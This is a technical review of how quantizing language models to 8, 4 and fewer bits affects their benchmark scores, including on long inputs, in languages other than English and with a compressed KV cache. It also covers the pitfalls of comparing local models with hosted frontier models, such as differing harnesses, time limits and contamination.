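Izawa and colleagues describe the AWQ loss as around 20%, which roughly matches the loss in points. Relative to the 16-bit scores of 58.1 and 65.2, the 4-bit AWQ copy lost about 39% on both tests.

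Plain rounding to 8 bits barely lowers this model's scores, so the 23-point loss in the 8-bit column must come from something other than a shortage of bits. Izawa and colleagues conclude that AWQ and Gemma 3 are incompatible. The model itself works well at 4 bits. Google's official 4-bit version of the same size, trained with the rounding built in, scored within a point of BF16 in Unsloth's MMLU test.

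Averages hide such cases. The three 4-bit copies of Gemma 3 27B lost 1.0, 1.5 and 22.7 points on BBH, so the mean loss of 8.4 isn't close to the loss of any one copy. A person downloads only one copy, so the mean doesn't describe what they will get. In the same study, Qwen3 32B with plain 4-bit rounding lost 43.3 points on MMLU Pro but 3.9 on BBH. A collapse on only one test looks more like broken output on that test than a general loss of ability.

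Settings matter within a single method too. Several teams have tested a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, with these results:

| Test | 16-bit | 4-bit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurt, Q4_K_M | 77.6 | 77.4 | −0.2 |
| Kurtić and colleagues, GPTQ | 82.8 | 82.9 | +0.1 |
| Lee, Park and colleagues, AWQ | 76.7 | 73.4 | −3.3 |
| Lee, Park and colleagues, GPTQ from the AutoGPTQ library | 76.7 | 72.3 | −4.3 |
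| Lee, Park and colleagues, GPTQ from the llmcompressor library | 76.7 | 70.0 | −6.7 |

GPTQ produced three of these files, with results ranging from a tiny gain to a loss of 6.7 points. Lee, Park and colleagues used the default number and length of calibration samples. Kurtić and colleagues chose their calibration text carefully and set each block's scale to minimise the squared error, rather than basing it on the block's largest weight.

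The two teams also disagree about which method is better. Lee, Park and colleagues found AWQ more accurate than GPTQ, but Kurtić and colleagues attribute that result to poor GPTQ settings. In Kurtić and colleagues' tests, the two methods performed about equally on academic benchmarks, but on HumanEval the 8B model scored 67.3 at BF16, 67.1 with GPTQ and 63.0 with AWQ. Careful quantization probably matters more than the choice between the two formats.

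They also disagree about how much Llama 3.1 405B loses with 8-bit weights. Lee, Park and colleagues tested an 8-bit copy that scored 10.9 points lower on the harder benchmarks than another 8-bit copy. Its MMLU Pro score was 18.2, compared with 60.0 for the 16-bit model. Kurtić and colleagues built an 8-bit integer copy with different settings and measured a loss of 0.7 points.

Rounding the activations as well as the weights adds another source of loss. *K2-Horizon* compared three 4-bit NVFP4 copies of its largest model, which has 375 billion weights, that differed only in the precision of their activations. The average score on three benchmarks fell by 0.74 points with 4-bit activations and by 0.07 with 8-bit activations, but rose by 0.75 with 16-bit activations. The differences are small, but they suggest that the loss came from the activations rather than the weights. llama.cpp's files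 mostly keep activations at higher precision, so this loss affects data-centre formats more than models run at home.

### Which abilities suffer most

*Capability-Specific Degradation of Quantized Small Language Models* (Rahimov, 2026) compares 16-bit and 4-bit NF4 copies of seven models, each with 1 to 4 billion weights, on six abilities. The table lists the loss as a share of the 16-bit score. Negative numbers are gains.

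| Ability | Average loss | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in several languages | 18.4% | 12.2 to 22.9% |
| Writing code | 9.4% | −6.1 to 22.6% |
| School mathematics in English | 7.9% | −2.6 to 18.1% |
| Factual science questions | 3.1% | −1.7 to 9.3% |
| Following instructions | 2.7% | −1.2 to 11.8% |
| Common sense | 2.6% | 1.7 to 5.1% |

The code average excludes SmolLM2 1.7B, which lost 57.2% but received its prompts in a different form. The multilingual mathematics average covers only the five models that scored high enough for a ratio to be meaningful.

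A loss looks larger as a percentage of the original score than in points. SmolLM2's 18.1% loss on school mathematics, for example, was a fall of 8.9 points, from 49.1 to 40.2. Each result comes from a single run, but all five models lost at least 12% on mathematics in several languages, which is unlikely to be chance. The ranking of the other abilities by loss varied a lot from model to model. English benchmarks are not a reliable way to judge a 4-bit version of a small model that will be used in another language.

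**Following instructions.** Lee, Park and colleagues single out instruction following as a weakness of quantised models. Their most striking example is a 4-bit AWQ copy of Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 47.5 on IFEval, compared with 76.2 for the original. A GPTQ copy of the same model scored 72.9, so most of the loss is specific to that AWQ copy. Kurtić and colleagues' 4-bit copies lost 1.5 points on IFEval at 8B and 0.7 at 70B, and gained 0.3 at 405B. Kurt's Q4_K_M file gained 0.1.

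Lee, Park and colleagues measured the 16-bit Llama 3.1 8B at 50.1 on IFEval, while Kurtić and colleagues got 77.8 and Kurt got 78.9. A gap of about 28 points before any rounding of the weights suggests that the model did not receive its prompts in the form it was trained on. The 4-bit copies that Lee, Park and colleagues tested lost 2 to 5 points, but a set-up that scores the 16-bit model so low is a weak guide to how well it follows instructions in normal use. A loss of 1 or 2 points is more plausible for a well-made 4-bit file.

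**Hallucination.** The same paper reports that quantised models struggle with hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact. Its evidence is that a 4-bit AWQ copy of Llama 2 13B scored 43.6 on TruthfulQA, while the smaller 16-bit Llama 2 7B scored 45.3. But the 16-bit Llama 2 13B scored only 44.0, so most of that gap existed before quantisation. TruthfulQA is also a multiple-choice test of popular misconceptions, so it is weak evidence of whether a 4-bit model will invent a reference or a date.

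**Rarely used knowledge.** Facts that a model met only a few times in training may be among the first it loses. The model often rates the right answer to an obscure question only slightly above the wrong ones, so a small disturbance can make it answer wrongly. In an earlier test of Qwen3.6 27B, Migdał found that the model kept most of its knowledge in files down to about 16 GB and could still draw good pictures in code at 12 GB. For a model of this size, 16 GB is a little under 5 bits per weight. A typical 4-bit file is therefore near the size at which the model starts to lose knowledge, and the steady losses Kurt found on MMLU are consistent with this. A user who needs obscure facts has more reason to choose a 5-bit or 6-bit file than one who mainly writes code.

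**Conversation.** Lee, Park and colleagues had GPT-4 grade open-ended conversations on a ten-point scale. The 4-bit copies lost the most points on coding and science questions and gained about a point on reasoning. When the researchers read the answers themselves, they found that GPT-4 had sometimes accepted wrong reasoning and had marked code down for having few comments. The gain in reasoning is therefore probably an artefact of the grading, since GPT-4 tended to give higher scores to the quantised models' shorter answers.

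### Models that reason before they answer

Rounding might do more harm to models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning, because it has more chances to cause an error. Kurt's review of earlier work, which cites the 2025 study *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, describes very low bit widths as especially risky for problems with many steps. It adds that the conclusions depend on whether the tester rounds the weights, the activations or the KV cache.

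In recent tests, larger models lost little or nothing at 4 bits. On GPQA questions, where Qwen3.8 27B reasons at length, its Q4_K_M file did about as well as BF16. The 32B and 36B K2-Horizon reasoning models, in the same file type, lost nothing on average across a set of tests that included AIME and GPQA. Long reasoning may help a model slightly degraded by quantization, since it gives the model room to correct mistakes.

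Some formats and model sizes lose more accuracy. With NVFP4, which also rounds the activations to 4 bits, the 32B K2-Horizon model fell from 81.8 to 78.8 on GPQA and from 92.6 to 91.1 on AIME. The family's 3.7B model lost 6.9 points on average with Q4_K_M. These tests all used short questions, and *K2-Horizon* warns that they do not show how accurate the models are near the limit of the context window, which the next section covers.

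When quantization has severely damaged a model, longer reasoning makes its answers worse. Migdał's 1-bit file of Qwen3.8 27B scored around chance on GPQA, and it did worse the longer it reasoned. A model that makes a mistake every few sentences cannot correct its work by writing more, because the added sentences contain mistakes too.

### Below 4 bits

As weights are stored in fewer bits, scores fall slowly at first and then collapse. Migdał found no measurable change in Qwen3.8 27B down to 4 bits, a noticeable drop on Terminal-Bench at 2 bits, and a useless model at 1 bit. The 2-bit copy still scored about as high on Terminal-Bench as some recent commercial models, a comparison that a later section examines.

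These files have more bits per weight than their names indicate. Based on the ratio of file sizes, Migdał's 2-bit file has about 3.1 bits per weight, his 1-bit file 1.8 and his Q4_K_M file 4.9.

Kurt's smallest 3-bit file, Q3_K_S, uses about 3.6 bits per weight, more than Migdał's 2-bit file. Yet Llama 3.1 8B lost 4 points on average and 9.3 on GSM8K with Q3_K_S, while the 2-bit copy of Qwen3.8 27B lost a little on GPQA and nothing visible on IFBench. The Qwen model is more than three times as large, and Unsloth mixed several bit widths in its file to protect the sensitive tensors. Both probably helped. The recipe also made a large difference among Kurt's 3-bit files, which scored 68.3 (Q3_K_S), 73.2 (Q3_K_M) and 74.1 (Q3_K_L) on GSM8K.

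Rounding error helps explain the collapse. Each bit removed multiplies the variance of the error by a larger factor: 4.6 going from 4 bits to 3, 5.4 from 3 to 2, and 9 from 2 to 1. A small increase in error changes only answers where the model's top choices were nearly tied, and it corrects some mistakes as well as causing others. Once the error is large enough to overturn answers to which the model gave high probability, almost every change is for the worse.

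### A larger 4-bit model or a smaller one at full precision

A 27-billion-weight model in BF16 does not fit on a 24 GB card, so people who own one usually choose between a large model in 4 bits and a small one in 16. The table pairs models from three studies. File sizes marked "about" are estimated from the number of weights, at 4.9 bits per weight for Q4_K_M.

| Study and test | Smaller model, 16-bit | Score | Larger model, 4-bit | Score |
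|---|---|---|---|---|
| García-Carrasco and colleagues, agent tasks | Qwen 3.5 9B, about 18 GB | 81.3 | Qwen 3.5 27B, about 17 GB | 98.7 |
| García-Carrasco and colleagues, agent tasks | Qwen 3.5 4B, about 8 GB | 69.3 | Qwen 3.5 9B, about 6 GB | 80.0 |
| García-Carrasco and colleagues, agent tasks | Qwen 3.5 2B, about 4 GB | 9.3 | Qwen 3.5 4B, about 2.5 GB | 77.3 |
| *K2-Horizon*, seven benchmarks | 7B, 18 GB | 79.4 | 32B, about 21 GB | 85.4 |
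| *K2-Horizon*, seven benchmarks | 3.7B, 10 GB | 73.2 | 7B, about 5.5 GB | 77.3 |
| Lee, Park and colleagues, six older benchmarks | Llama 2 7B, 14 GB | 53.1 | Llama 2 13B, 6.5 GB | 57.8 |
| Lee, Park and colleagues, six older benchmarks | Llama 3.2 1B, 2 GB | 47.8 | Llama 3.2 3B, 1.5 GB | 59.8 |

The larger 4-bit model did better in every pair and used less memory in most of them. Some of the gaps were very large. The 2B Qwen model often failed to follow the tool-calling format at any precision, while the 4B model in 4 bits completed more than three quarters of the tasks. The extra training and capacity of a larger model improve results much more than 11 additional bits per weight.

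Lee, Park and colleagues note two exceptions to this pattern, instruction following and TruthfulQA, on which the 16-bit Llama 2 7B beat the 4-bit 13B. The TruthfulQA result has little to do with rounding, since the 16-bit 13B also lost to the 7B. On IFEval, the instruction-following test, rounding lowered the 13B's score from 37.5 at 16 bits to 33.3 with AWQ, below the 7B's 35.3. These are 2023 models with low scores, and the results for the newer pairs in the table are not detailed enough to show whether the exception persists.

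The choice between a larger 4-bit model and a smaller 16-bit one also depends on how much memory the context needs. The 32B K2-Horizon model stores a key and a value for every token in all 64 of its layers, which takes 262,144 bytes per token. On a 24 GB card, its 4-bit weights would leave room for about 10,000 tokens. The 16-bit 7B model would leave room for about 40,000, and a 4-bit copy of it for around 125,000. The 32B model's published score comes from runs with 65,536 tokens, which would not fit on that card. The Qwen models avoid this problem because most of their layers don't need a cache that grows with the context. García-Carrasco and colleagues ran the 27B model in 4 bits and the 9B model in 16 bits on one RTX 4090, each with 131,072 tokens of context and an 8-bit cache.

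The larger model is also slower at the same bit width, because the card has to read more weights for every token. The 4-bit 27B model took a median of 79 seconds per agent task, and the 4-bit 9B model took 43.

None of the studies above compares a large model at 2 bits with a smaller one at 4 bits, so it is unclear whether the larger model would still do better. A 12 GB card can hold either. The 2-bit file of Qwen3.8 27B would leave room for about 18,000 tokens of context if nothing else used the memory, and a 4-bit 9B model would leave more than 5 GB for context. Owners of these cards would have to test both on their own tasks to find out which works better.

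## What 4-bit weights cost on long inputs

On a 24 GB card, Llama 3.1 8B at BF16 leaves room for about 60,000 tokens of context, while 4-bit weights leave room for the model's full 128,000. Using 4-bit weights to gain context is worthwhile only if the quantized model can still use the extra tokens. Most of the previous section's results come from short questions, which don't test this.

The two main studies of 4-bit weights on long inputs disagree less than their summaries suggest, and they partly tested the same files. One found large losses, and the other found that 4-bit models kept over 99% of their accuracy up to 64,000 tokens.

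### Losses that grow with the input

*Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 with 7, 32 and 72 billion. It compared each BF16 original with two 8-bit copies (floating-point and GPTQ) and three 4-bit copies (AWQ, GPTQ and the BitsAndBytes library's NF4). All 30 versions ran in vLLM on the same set of about 9,700 examples.

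Most of the examples test retrieval. The RULER benchmark hides key-value pairs in a long text, and the model must return the value for a given key. In one variant the values are 32-character codes, and in another the model must find several values for the same key. ONERULER has similar tasks in 26 languages, and in half of its questions the requested item isn't in the text, so the correct answer is that there is none. In NoCha, the model reads a book and two nearly identical claims about it, one true and one false, and must judge both correctly.

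Averaged over all tasks and models, each 8-bit method lost less than 1 point, AWQ lost 1.8, GPTQ 2.7 and NF4 6.9. These averages include tests of writing from short prompts, so they understate the losses on long inputs. Mekala and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the RULER results at each length. Its coefficients imply these scores for a typical model on a typical task:

| Version | 8K tokens | 64K | 128K |
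|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 99.6% | 78% | 60% |
| 8-bit GPTQ | 99.2% | 78% | 59% |
| 4-bit AWQ | 99.2% | 77% | 52% |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 98.3% | 72% | 46% |
| 4-bit NF4 | 99.2% | 64% | 32% |

At 8K, all versions score nearly perfectly. At 64K, AWQ is statistically indistinguishable from BF16, but at 128K all three 4-bit methods do significantly worse than BF16. Simple averages over the five models give somewhat smaller losses, and the largest 4-bit loss is 23 points, at 128K.

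The original model also gets much worse as the input grows, losing about 40 points between 8K and 128K. That drop is far larger than the loss from AWQ or GPTQ at any length. Someone who fills a 128K window is likely to see many retrieval errors even with BF16 weights.

The effect of 4-bit weights varies widely between models. On ONERULER, the NF4 copy of Llama 3.1 70B fell by 59 points (the paper's appendix gives 66), while Qwen 2.5 72B gained 0.6 with the same method. Weighting the paper's results by the number of languages gives an average NF4 loss of about 13 points across the five models, and Llama 70B alone accounts for nearly 12 of them.

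But NF4 also did badly on other models. On RULER at 64K and 128K, Llama 8B lost 30.7 points with NF4, Qwen 7B lost 29.7 and Qwen 32B lost 15.7. Yet the NF4 version of Llama 8B scored higher on ONERULER than any other version of that model. This may be because a damaged model answers "none" too often, which earns points on the half of the questions where that is the right answer.

NF4 rounds the weights as the model loads, without the calibration data that AWQ and GPTQ use. Many people get NF4 when they load a model in 4-bit with Hugging Face's library. Neither of the two main studies tested a llama.cpp file such as Q4_K_M. Q4_K_M did about as well as GPTQ on short questions, so its losses on long inputs are probably closer to those of AWQ and GPTQ than to NF4's, but that is a guess.

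The writing tests showed smaller effects. On short biographies, the 4-bit copies lost 1.3 to 2.1 points on a measure of factual accuracy, mostly because they more often wrote nothing that could be checked. Llama 70B did this in 29% of its answers at BF16 and 52% with NF4. On stories that had to meet up to 39 conditions, AWQ and GPTQ did slightly better than the original. Outputs in these tests stayed below 650 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about a model that reasons for 8,000 tokens.

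### Red Hat's result and why it differs

Red Hat's *How well do quantized models handle long-context tasks?* reports nearly 200,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on RULER, at six lengths from 4K to 128K tokens. Two 8-bit formats and a calibrated 4-bit GPTQ version mostly kept over 99.5% of the original model's score at each length. The exception was the 4-bit version at 128K, which kept 85% for the 8B model and 88% for the 70B model. Red Hat gives this drop less weight because the original models scored below 65 at that length, which makes the ratio noisy.

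The page is dated 3 February 2024, which can't be right. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and the page refers to a study from October of that year. The correct date is probably February 2025.

The paper by Kurtić and colleagues, from the same team, gives only one RULER score per model, averaged over all the lengths. The 4-bit copy scored 81.1 against the original's 82.8 at 8B, and 82.2 against 83.3 at 70B. The 8B copy's average loss of 1.7 points over six lengths adds up to about 10 points. If that copy matched the original up to 64K, the whole loss came at 128K. This fits Red Hat's figure, in which the copy kept 85% of an original score somewhat below 65. The 8B copy could therefore have kept 98% of the original's average score and still lost about 10 points at 128K.

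Both studies found almost no loss at 8K and a clear loss at 128K, but they disagree about how large the loss is on long inputs. The GPTQ copy of Llama 8B lost an average of 21.2 points over 64K and 128K in Mekala and colleagues' RULER tests. Red Hat's figures imply a loss of about 5 points over the same two lengths.

The choice of tasks most likely explains this gap. Better calibration can't, because Mekala and colleagues used the same GPTQ files that Kurtić's team had made. Red Hat ran RULER's default mix of tasks, which includes question answering, counting words and following chains of variables as well as retrieval. Mekala's team ran only retrieval, in harder variants, and marked each answer right or wrong with no partial credit. If a model had a 1% chance of getting each character wrong when copying 32-character codes, more than a quarter of its codes would contain an error. A user who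 wants a summary of a report can tolerate such errors, but one who needs an account number from page 300 can't.

How the maker produced the file still matters for other copies. *CAGE* (2025), a method for training a model with the rounding built in, compared four 4-bit versions of a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on RULER:

| Version | Average RULER score |
|---|---|
| Original at full precision, not fine-tuned | 88.3 |
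| 4-bit, *CAGE* training | 73.2 |
| 4-bit, an earlier training method | 68.7 |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 65.1 |
| 4-bit, plain rounding | 41.5 |

The fine-tuning may have caused some of the drop from 88.3, so the table may overstate the loss from 4-bit weights. But the 4-bit copies differ from one another by up to 32 points, which is more than either main study found between a GPTQ copy and its original.

NoCha adds almost nothing to the comparison. Guessing gets both claims right 25% of the time, and the BF16 models averaged around 30%, so quantisation could lower their scores by only about 5 points before they reached chance. None of the quantised methods differed significantly from BF16 overall, but that isn't evidence that 4-bit models can reason about a novel as well as their originals, since the originals could hardly do it either. Long tests often have this problem. *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error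 Quantized Attention* (2026) left out its 128K retrieval test because the uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B scored 0% on it.

Perplexity gives a much gentler picture of 128K inputs. *StrataFlux* (2026) measured it on a collection of books, for two 8-billion-weight models and two careful 4-bit methods:

| Model | BF16 | 4-bit, better method | 4-bit, other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.32 | 10.51 | 10.77 |
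| Qwen3 8B | 12.89 | 13.02 | 13.28 |

With 4-bit weights, perplexity on long inputs rose by between 1% and 4.4%, about the same as on short Wikipedia passages. With 2-bit weights, it rose by up to 54% on Llama. On an RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory, the BF16 version of Qwen3 8B ran out of memory on these long inputs, while the 2-, 3- and 4-bit versions all ran.

Perplexity averages over every token in the text, while a retrieval question depends on the few tokens of the answer, so both results can be true. A method that ranks well on perplexity can also rank poorly on retrieval. *Rethinking RoPE Scaling in Quantized LLM* (2025) ranked NF4 best of its methods on perplexity at lengths up to about 20,000 tokens, but NF4 was the worst 4-bit method for retrieval at 64K and 128K.

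### Why long inputs might suffer more

**Position errors.** Mekala and colleagues suggest that rounding errors in how the model encodes position build up over a long text. Many models, including Llama and Qwen, mark a token's position by rotating its keys by angles that grow with each token. An error of 0.00001 radians per token adds up to 0.01 radians at token 1,000 and 1.28 radians (73 degrees) at token 128,000.

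They didn't test this idea, and it seems unlikely to explain the gap on its own. The program computes the angles from the model's settings and doesn't store them as weights, so rounding the weights doesn't change them. The BF16 original would have the same position errors. The work they cite for the idea is about training models in BF16.

In layers that keep a running state, each token updates the state, so an early error can affect everything after it. *LinQuant* (2026) tested low-precision versions of Nemotron-H, which combines such layers with ordinary attention layers. The gap between these versions and the 16-bit original grew with length up to 8,192 tokens. The retrieval gap also widened at full length, especially when the text contained several similar keys.

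This matters for home users because three quarters of the layers in Qwen3.6 27B keep a running state. But *LinQuant* also rounded the calculations inside those layers, whereas llama.cpp mostly does them at higher precision. The paper is therefore reasonable evidence that errors can accumulate this way, but weak evidence that they do in a Q4_K_M file.

To retrieve a fact, some of the model's attention heads have to score the right key above every other key in the text. *ZenMargin* (2026) found that the top key often leads by a small margin, so small errors can put another key ahead. It also found that these errors concentrate along a few directions that many keys share, so they don't average out. A longer text has more competing keys, which would explain why the damage grows with length.

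Of the three explanations, this one fits the retrieval results best, but it comes from models that did the attention calculation itself in 4 bits. Rounded weights also produce slightly wrong keys, so they could have the same effect. *ZenMargin* didn't test that case.

4-bit models may lose more on long inputs simply because those tasks are harder. Dutta and colleagues found that quantisation mostly changes answers the model was unsure of, and a model at the limit of its abilities is unsure of more answers. If difficulty is the cause, any task on which the original model scores only 60% would show a larger 4-bit loss than an easier task, whatever its length. However, in Mekala and colleagues' tests, harder kinds of retrieval didn't consistently show larger losses than easier ones. A tester could distinguish the effect of length from that of difficulty by comparing losses on a hard short test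 and an easy long one that the original model passes equally often.

### Languages other than English

Mekala and colleagues found that 4-bit losses in other languages can be up to five times as large as in English. On ONERULER at 64K and 128K, the 4-bit methods lost 2.1 to 4.6 points in English. NF4 lost 14 points in other languages with plenty of training text and 8.4 points in four languages with little (Hindi, Sesotho, Swahili and Tamil). The 8-bit copies stayed within 2 points of the original in every group.

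The paper's statistical results support a narrower claim. This table converts them into the fall in the odds of a right answer, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one, over all three lengths:

| Method | English | 21 other well-resourced languages | 4 low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | 16% | 7% | 16% |
| GPTQ | 15% | 18% | 14% |
| NF4 | 24% | 53% | 32% |

With AWQ and GPTQ, English did no better than the other languages. Only the losses in other languages were statistically significant, but English was one of 26 languages and so had far fewer examples. NF4 did more harm outside English, and Llama 70B's collapse probably explains much of that. Script made no consistent difference. GPTQ lost slightly more on non-Latin scripts, while NF4 lost more on Latin ones.

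*Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (Hossain, Shafin and Al Mumin, 2026) is limited evidence on 4-bit weights and long inputs, because its only quantized copies were 8-bit and its five multiple-choice tests were short. Of the three models tested, Qwen 2.5 7B lost almost nothing. Llama 3.1 8B lost 2.5 points on a Bangla version of MMLU, a drop that could be chance on 729 questions, and less than 1 point on the other tests.

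The third model, gpt-oss-20b, fell from 44.0% to 18.8% on a test of common sense. 8-bit rounding is very unlikely to have caused this, because OpenAI released the main weights of gpt-oss in 4 bits, so an 8-bit copy should lose next to nothing. The copy ran in a different program from the original, and its name includes "ShiningValiant3", which suggests that someone had also modified the model. Hossain and colleagues note that they can't separate the effect of the model from that of the file format.

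Neither study shows how much capability a 4-bit model loses on long Bangla documents. The best related evidence is that small 4-bit models lost at least 12% on multilingual mathematics and that localbench measured large drift on non-Latin text. Both are good reasons to test in the language of the work, with AWQ, GPTQ or a llama.cpp file rather than NF4.

### Compressing the cache as well

Storing the KV cache in fewer bits rounds the keys and values themselves, not only the weights that produce them, and the loss can be severe. *D-Quant* (2026) tested Qwen3 8B on RULER with the cache at 16 bits and at about 2.25 bits using KIVI, an older compression method:

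| Input length | 16-bit cache | KIVI, 2.25 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | 94.7 | 84.2 |
| 16K | 93.3 | 78.4 |
| 32K | 91.3 | 69.4 |
| 64K | 78.8 | 48.3 |
| 128K | 72.1 | 33.8 |

KIVI's loss grew from 10 points at 4K tokens to 38 at 128K. The method in *D-Quant* uses the same number of bits and averaged 86.5 over all lengths, against 87.3 for the 16-bit cache. On another set of long-document tasks, KIVI lost only 2.9 points, so testing on that set alone would have missed most of the loss.

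Accuracy with a 4-bit KV cache depends heavily on the quantization method. In *Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression* (2026), a crude 4-bit method lowered Qwen3 8B's score on finding answers in a text from 0.73 to 0.43 at 4K tokens, and from 0.60 to 0.16 at 8K. A more careful method at 4.89 bits kept scores within 0.01 of the original at both lengths. llama.cpp's 4-bit cache uses the Q4_0 format, which should do better than the crude method because of its small blocks, but these tests didn't include it.

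Compression hurts some tasks more than others. *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* tested Llama 3.1 8B with compressed attention at 32K context and found perfect scores on all four retrieval tests but a 10-point loss on counting words. The average loss over 140 trials was 1.9 points, barely distinguishable from zero.

An 8-bit cache is much safer than a 4-bit one but may still reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues added an 8-bit cache to models that already had 4-bit floating-point weights and 8-bit activations. On openPangu-Embedded 7B, a Huawei model, average accuracy fell by a further 1.1 points (from 59.6% to 58.5%) for copies made with GPTQ and by only 0.2 points for copies made with plain rounding. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy changed by less than half a point for most methods. They conclude that 8-bit compression is "not risk-free".

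The five multiple-choice tests have short questions, so the cache never held much text. The results therefore can't show whether an 8-bit cache does more harm at 100,000 tokens, the length at which a home user would want one. Ollama's advice that the loss is usually unnoticeable is a reasonable starting point, but someone who relies on exact retrieval should compare a 16-bit and an 8-bit cache at full length on their own documents.

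### Windows of 256K tokens and more

As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published tests comparing 4-bit weights with the original weights on inputs of 256K tokens or more. The 2026 work on long inputs stops at 128K, and much of it uses 8-billion-weight models from 2024 and 2025. Qwen3.8 27B has a window of 262,144 tokens and Qwen4 35B-A3B has one of 1,048,576, so most of these models' range is untested at 4 bits.

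The older results may not carry over to the recent Qwen models, because most layers in those models keep a running state. That could make long inputs either easier or harder for a 4-bit copy. Migdał's agent tests of Qwen3.8 27B reserved 98,000 tokens, but a coding agent can reread a file it has lost track of, so those tests are less demanding than a single question about a long document.

The gap in the evidence matters less for a 24 GB card. With a 16-bit cache, the Q4_K_M file of Qwen3.8 27B leaves room for about 64K tokens. At that length, carefully made 4-bit versions of older models lost little or nothing in one study and up to about 6 points in the other. Filling the whole window on that card would require a 4-bit cache as well as 4-bit weights, and nobody appears to have published a test of that combination with the window full.

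## Comparing a local model with a frontier model

A tester can compare a 4-bit file with its BF16 original while keeping everything else the same, but can control very little when comparing a local model with a frontier model, because the frontier model runs on its developer's servers. The developer usually doesn't publish how many weights the model has or how many bits each one uses. It may add its own instructions before the user's prompt, and it can change the service at any time. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, the software company founder Alex Ellis (2026) cites estimates of 0.5 to 2 trillion weights for the leading models, roughly 20 to 75 times as many as Qwen3.8 27B.

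A test of a local model against a frontier model compares two whole set-ups. The result can still help someone choose between them, but some differences between set-ups are larger than the reported gaps between models.

### Which side each difference favours

The harness can change a score by more than 20 points. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists several commercial models both in the developer's own harness, such as OpenAI's Codex CLI or Anthropic's Claude Code, and in Terminus 2, which the Terminal-Bench team provides for testing models rather than agents.

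| Model | Developer's harness | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.1% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.3% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 79.1% | 68.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.5% | 51.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.1% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.1% | 70.7% |

Running both models in a neutral harness usually favours the local model. For example, a local model that scored 65% would beat GPT-5.4 running in Terminus 2 but trail GPT-5.4 running in Codex CLI by 12 points, and Codex CLI is closer to what a paying user gets. A vendor's own harness can favour the frontier model instead, since a local model in Claude Code has to work with prompts and tools that Anthropic designed for Claude.

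Built-in tools give a model an advantage, and the hosted model is usually the one that has them. On BabyVision, a test of visual reasoning, Qwen lists Qwen3.8 27B at 65.7 without "CI", presumably a code interpreter, and at 85.6 with it. Both runs use the same weights, so someone running the model locally without that tool should expect the lower score.

Reasoning effort is hard to match between the two models because some agent harnesses set or adjust it in ways that a tester cannot see or correct, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The tester can always set the local model to its highest level, so a careless comparison tends to favour the local model. A long context window favours the frontier model, but only on tasks long enough to need it.

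A local model on a slow machine can run out of time on benchmarks with time limits. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 takes an average of 11 minutes per task. In 11 minutes, a home machine producing 13 tokens a second writes about 8,600 tokens, about as many as Qwen3.8 27B needs to reason through one hard science question.

More time and processors can raise a small model's score a lot. In *TB2 evaluation progress*, zhiyuanhusf (2026) ran Qwen3.6 27B on Terminal-Bench 2.0. With the standard limits on time, memory and processors, the model passed about 45.5% of the tasks. With twelve times the time and 24 processors per task, it came close to the 59.5% that Qwen had published, although some tasks got stuck and a few never produced a result. Unsloth's copy of the model's description lists Qwen's own settings as three hours per task, 32 processors and 48 GB of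 memory.

Frontier models gain from extra time too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model scored 82% on version 2.0 under standard conditions. It scored 92.1% when it had four hours per task, about four times the usual limit, and the benchmark included the corrections that later became version 2.1.

Terminal-Bench enforces time limits on its own leaderboard. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes an entry that would have taken first place, but its makers had allowed 30 minutes for every task when most tasks allowed 5. Terminal-Bench withdrew the score until the makers reran the test with the proper limits. The entry still came first, so the extra time had not decided the ranking in that case. Nobody enforces the limits when a blog post gives a local model three hours and copies the frontier model's score from the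 leaderboard.

Wrong sampling settings mostly hurt the local side, because the developer's own service normally has the right ones.

Some models have seen the test questions, or many like them, in training. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind closed models on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. The larger gap on private benchmarks could mean that open models trained more heavily on public tests, though the private tests may also measure different abilities. Epoch AI thinks developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so small models may be worse affected.

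Finally, testers tend to tune the local model and few put the same work into the hosted one. Tuning can matter a lot: changing one setting took a local model from 0 to 100 points on one of Los Techies's tasks. Developers' comparisons can be uneven too. On SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, Qwen lists Qwen3.8 27B at 61.7 and Opus 4.6 at 53.4. Qwen corrected faulty tasks in the benchmark and reran the other models, but kept the officially reported score for Opus 4.6. Corrections usually raise scores, so some of the 8-point lead may come from the corrected tasks. Another of Qwen3.8's leads, 79.0 to 63.8, is on a benchmark Qwen made.

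### Scores that belong to a service

An open-weight model's headline score can come from a version that home users don't have. On its page for Qwen3.8 27B, Qwen announces a hosted version with built-in tools and a default context window of one million tokens. The downloadable weights natively handle 262,144 tokens. Users can extend that to a million with YaRN, which rescales how the model encodes positions, but Qwen warns that this may reduce quality on shorter texts. Qwen's recommended output lengths also assume the million-token window.

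The published coding scores don't seem to depend on the hosted version, which wasn't yet available when the model was released in August 2026. Qwen gives a 256K window for three of the scores, and Migdał reproduced the Terminal-Bench score from the downloaded weights with a 98k window. But later scores from the hosted version, which has a longer window and tools, could easily circulate under the same model name.

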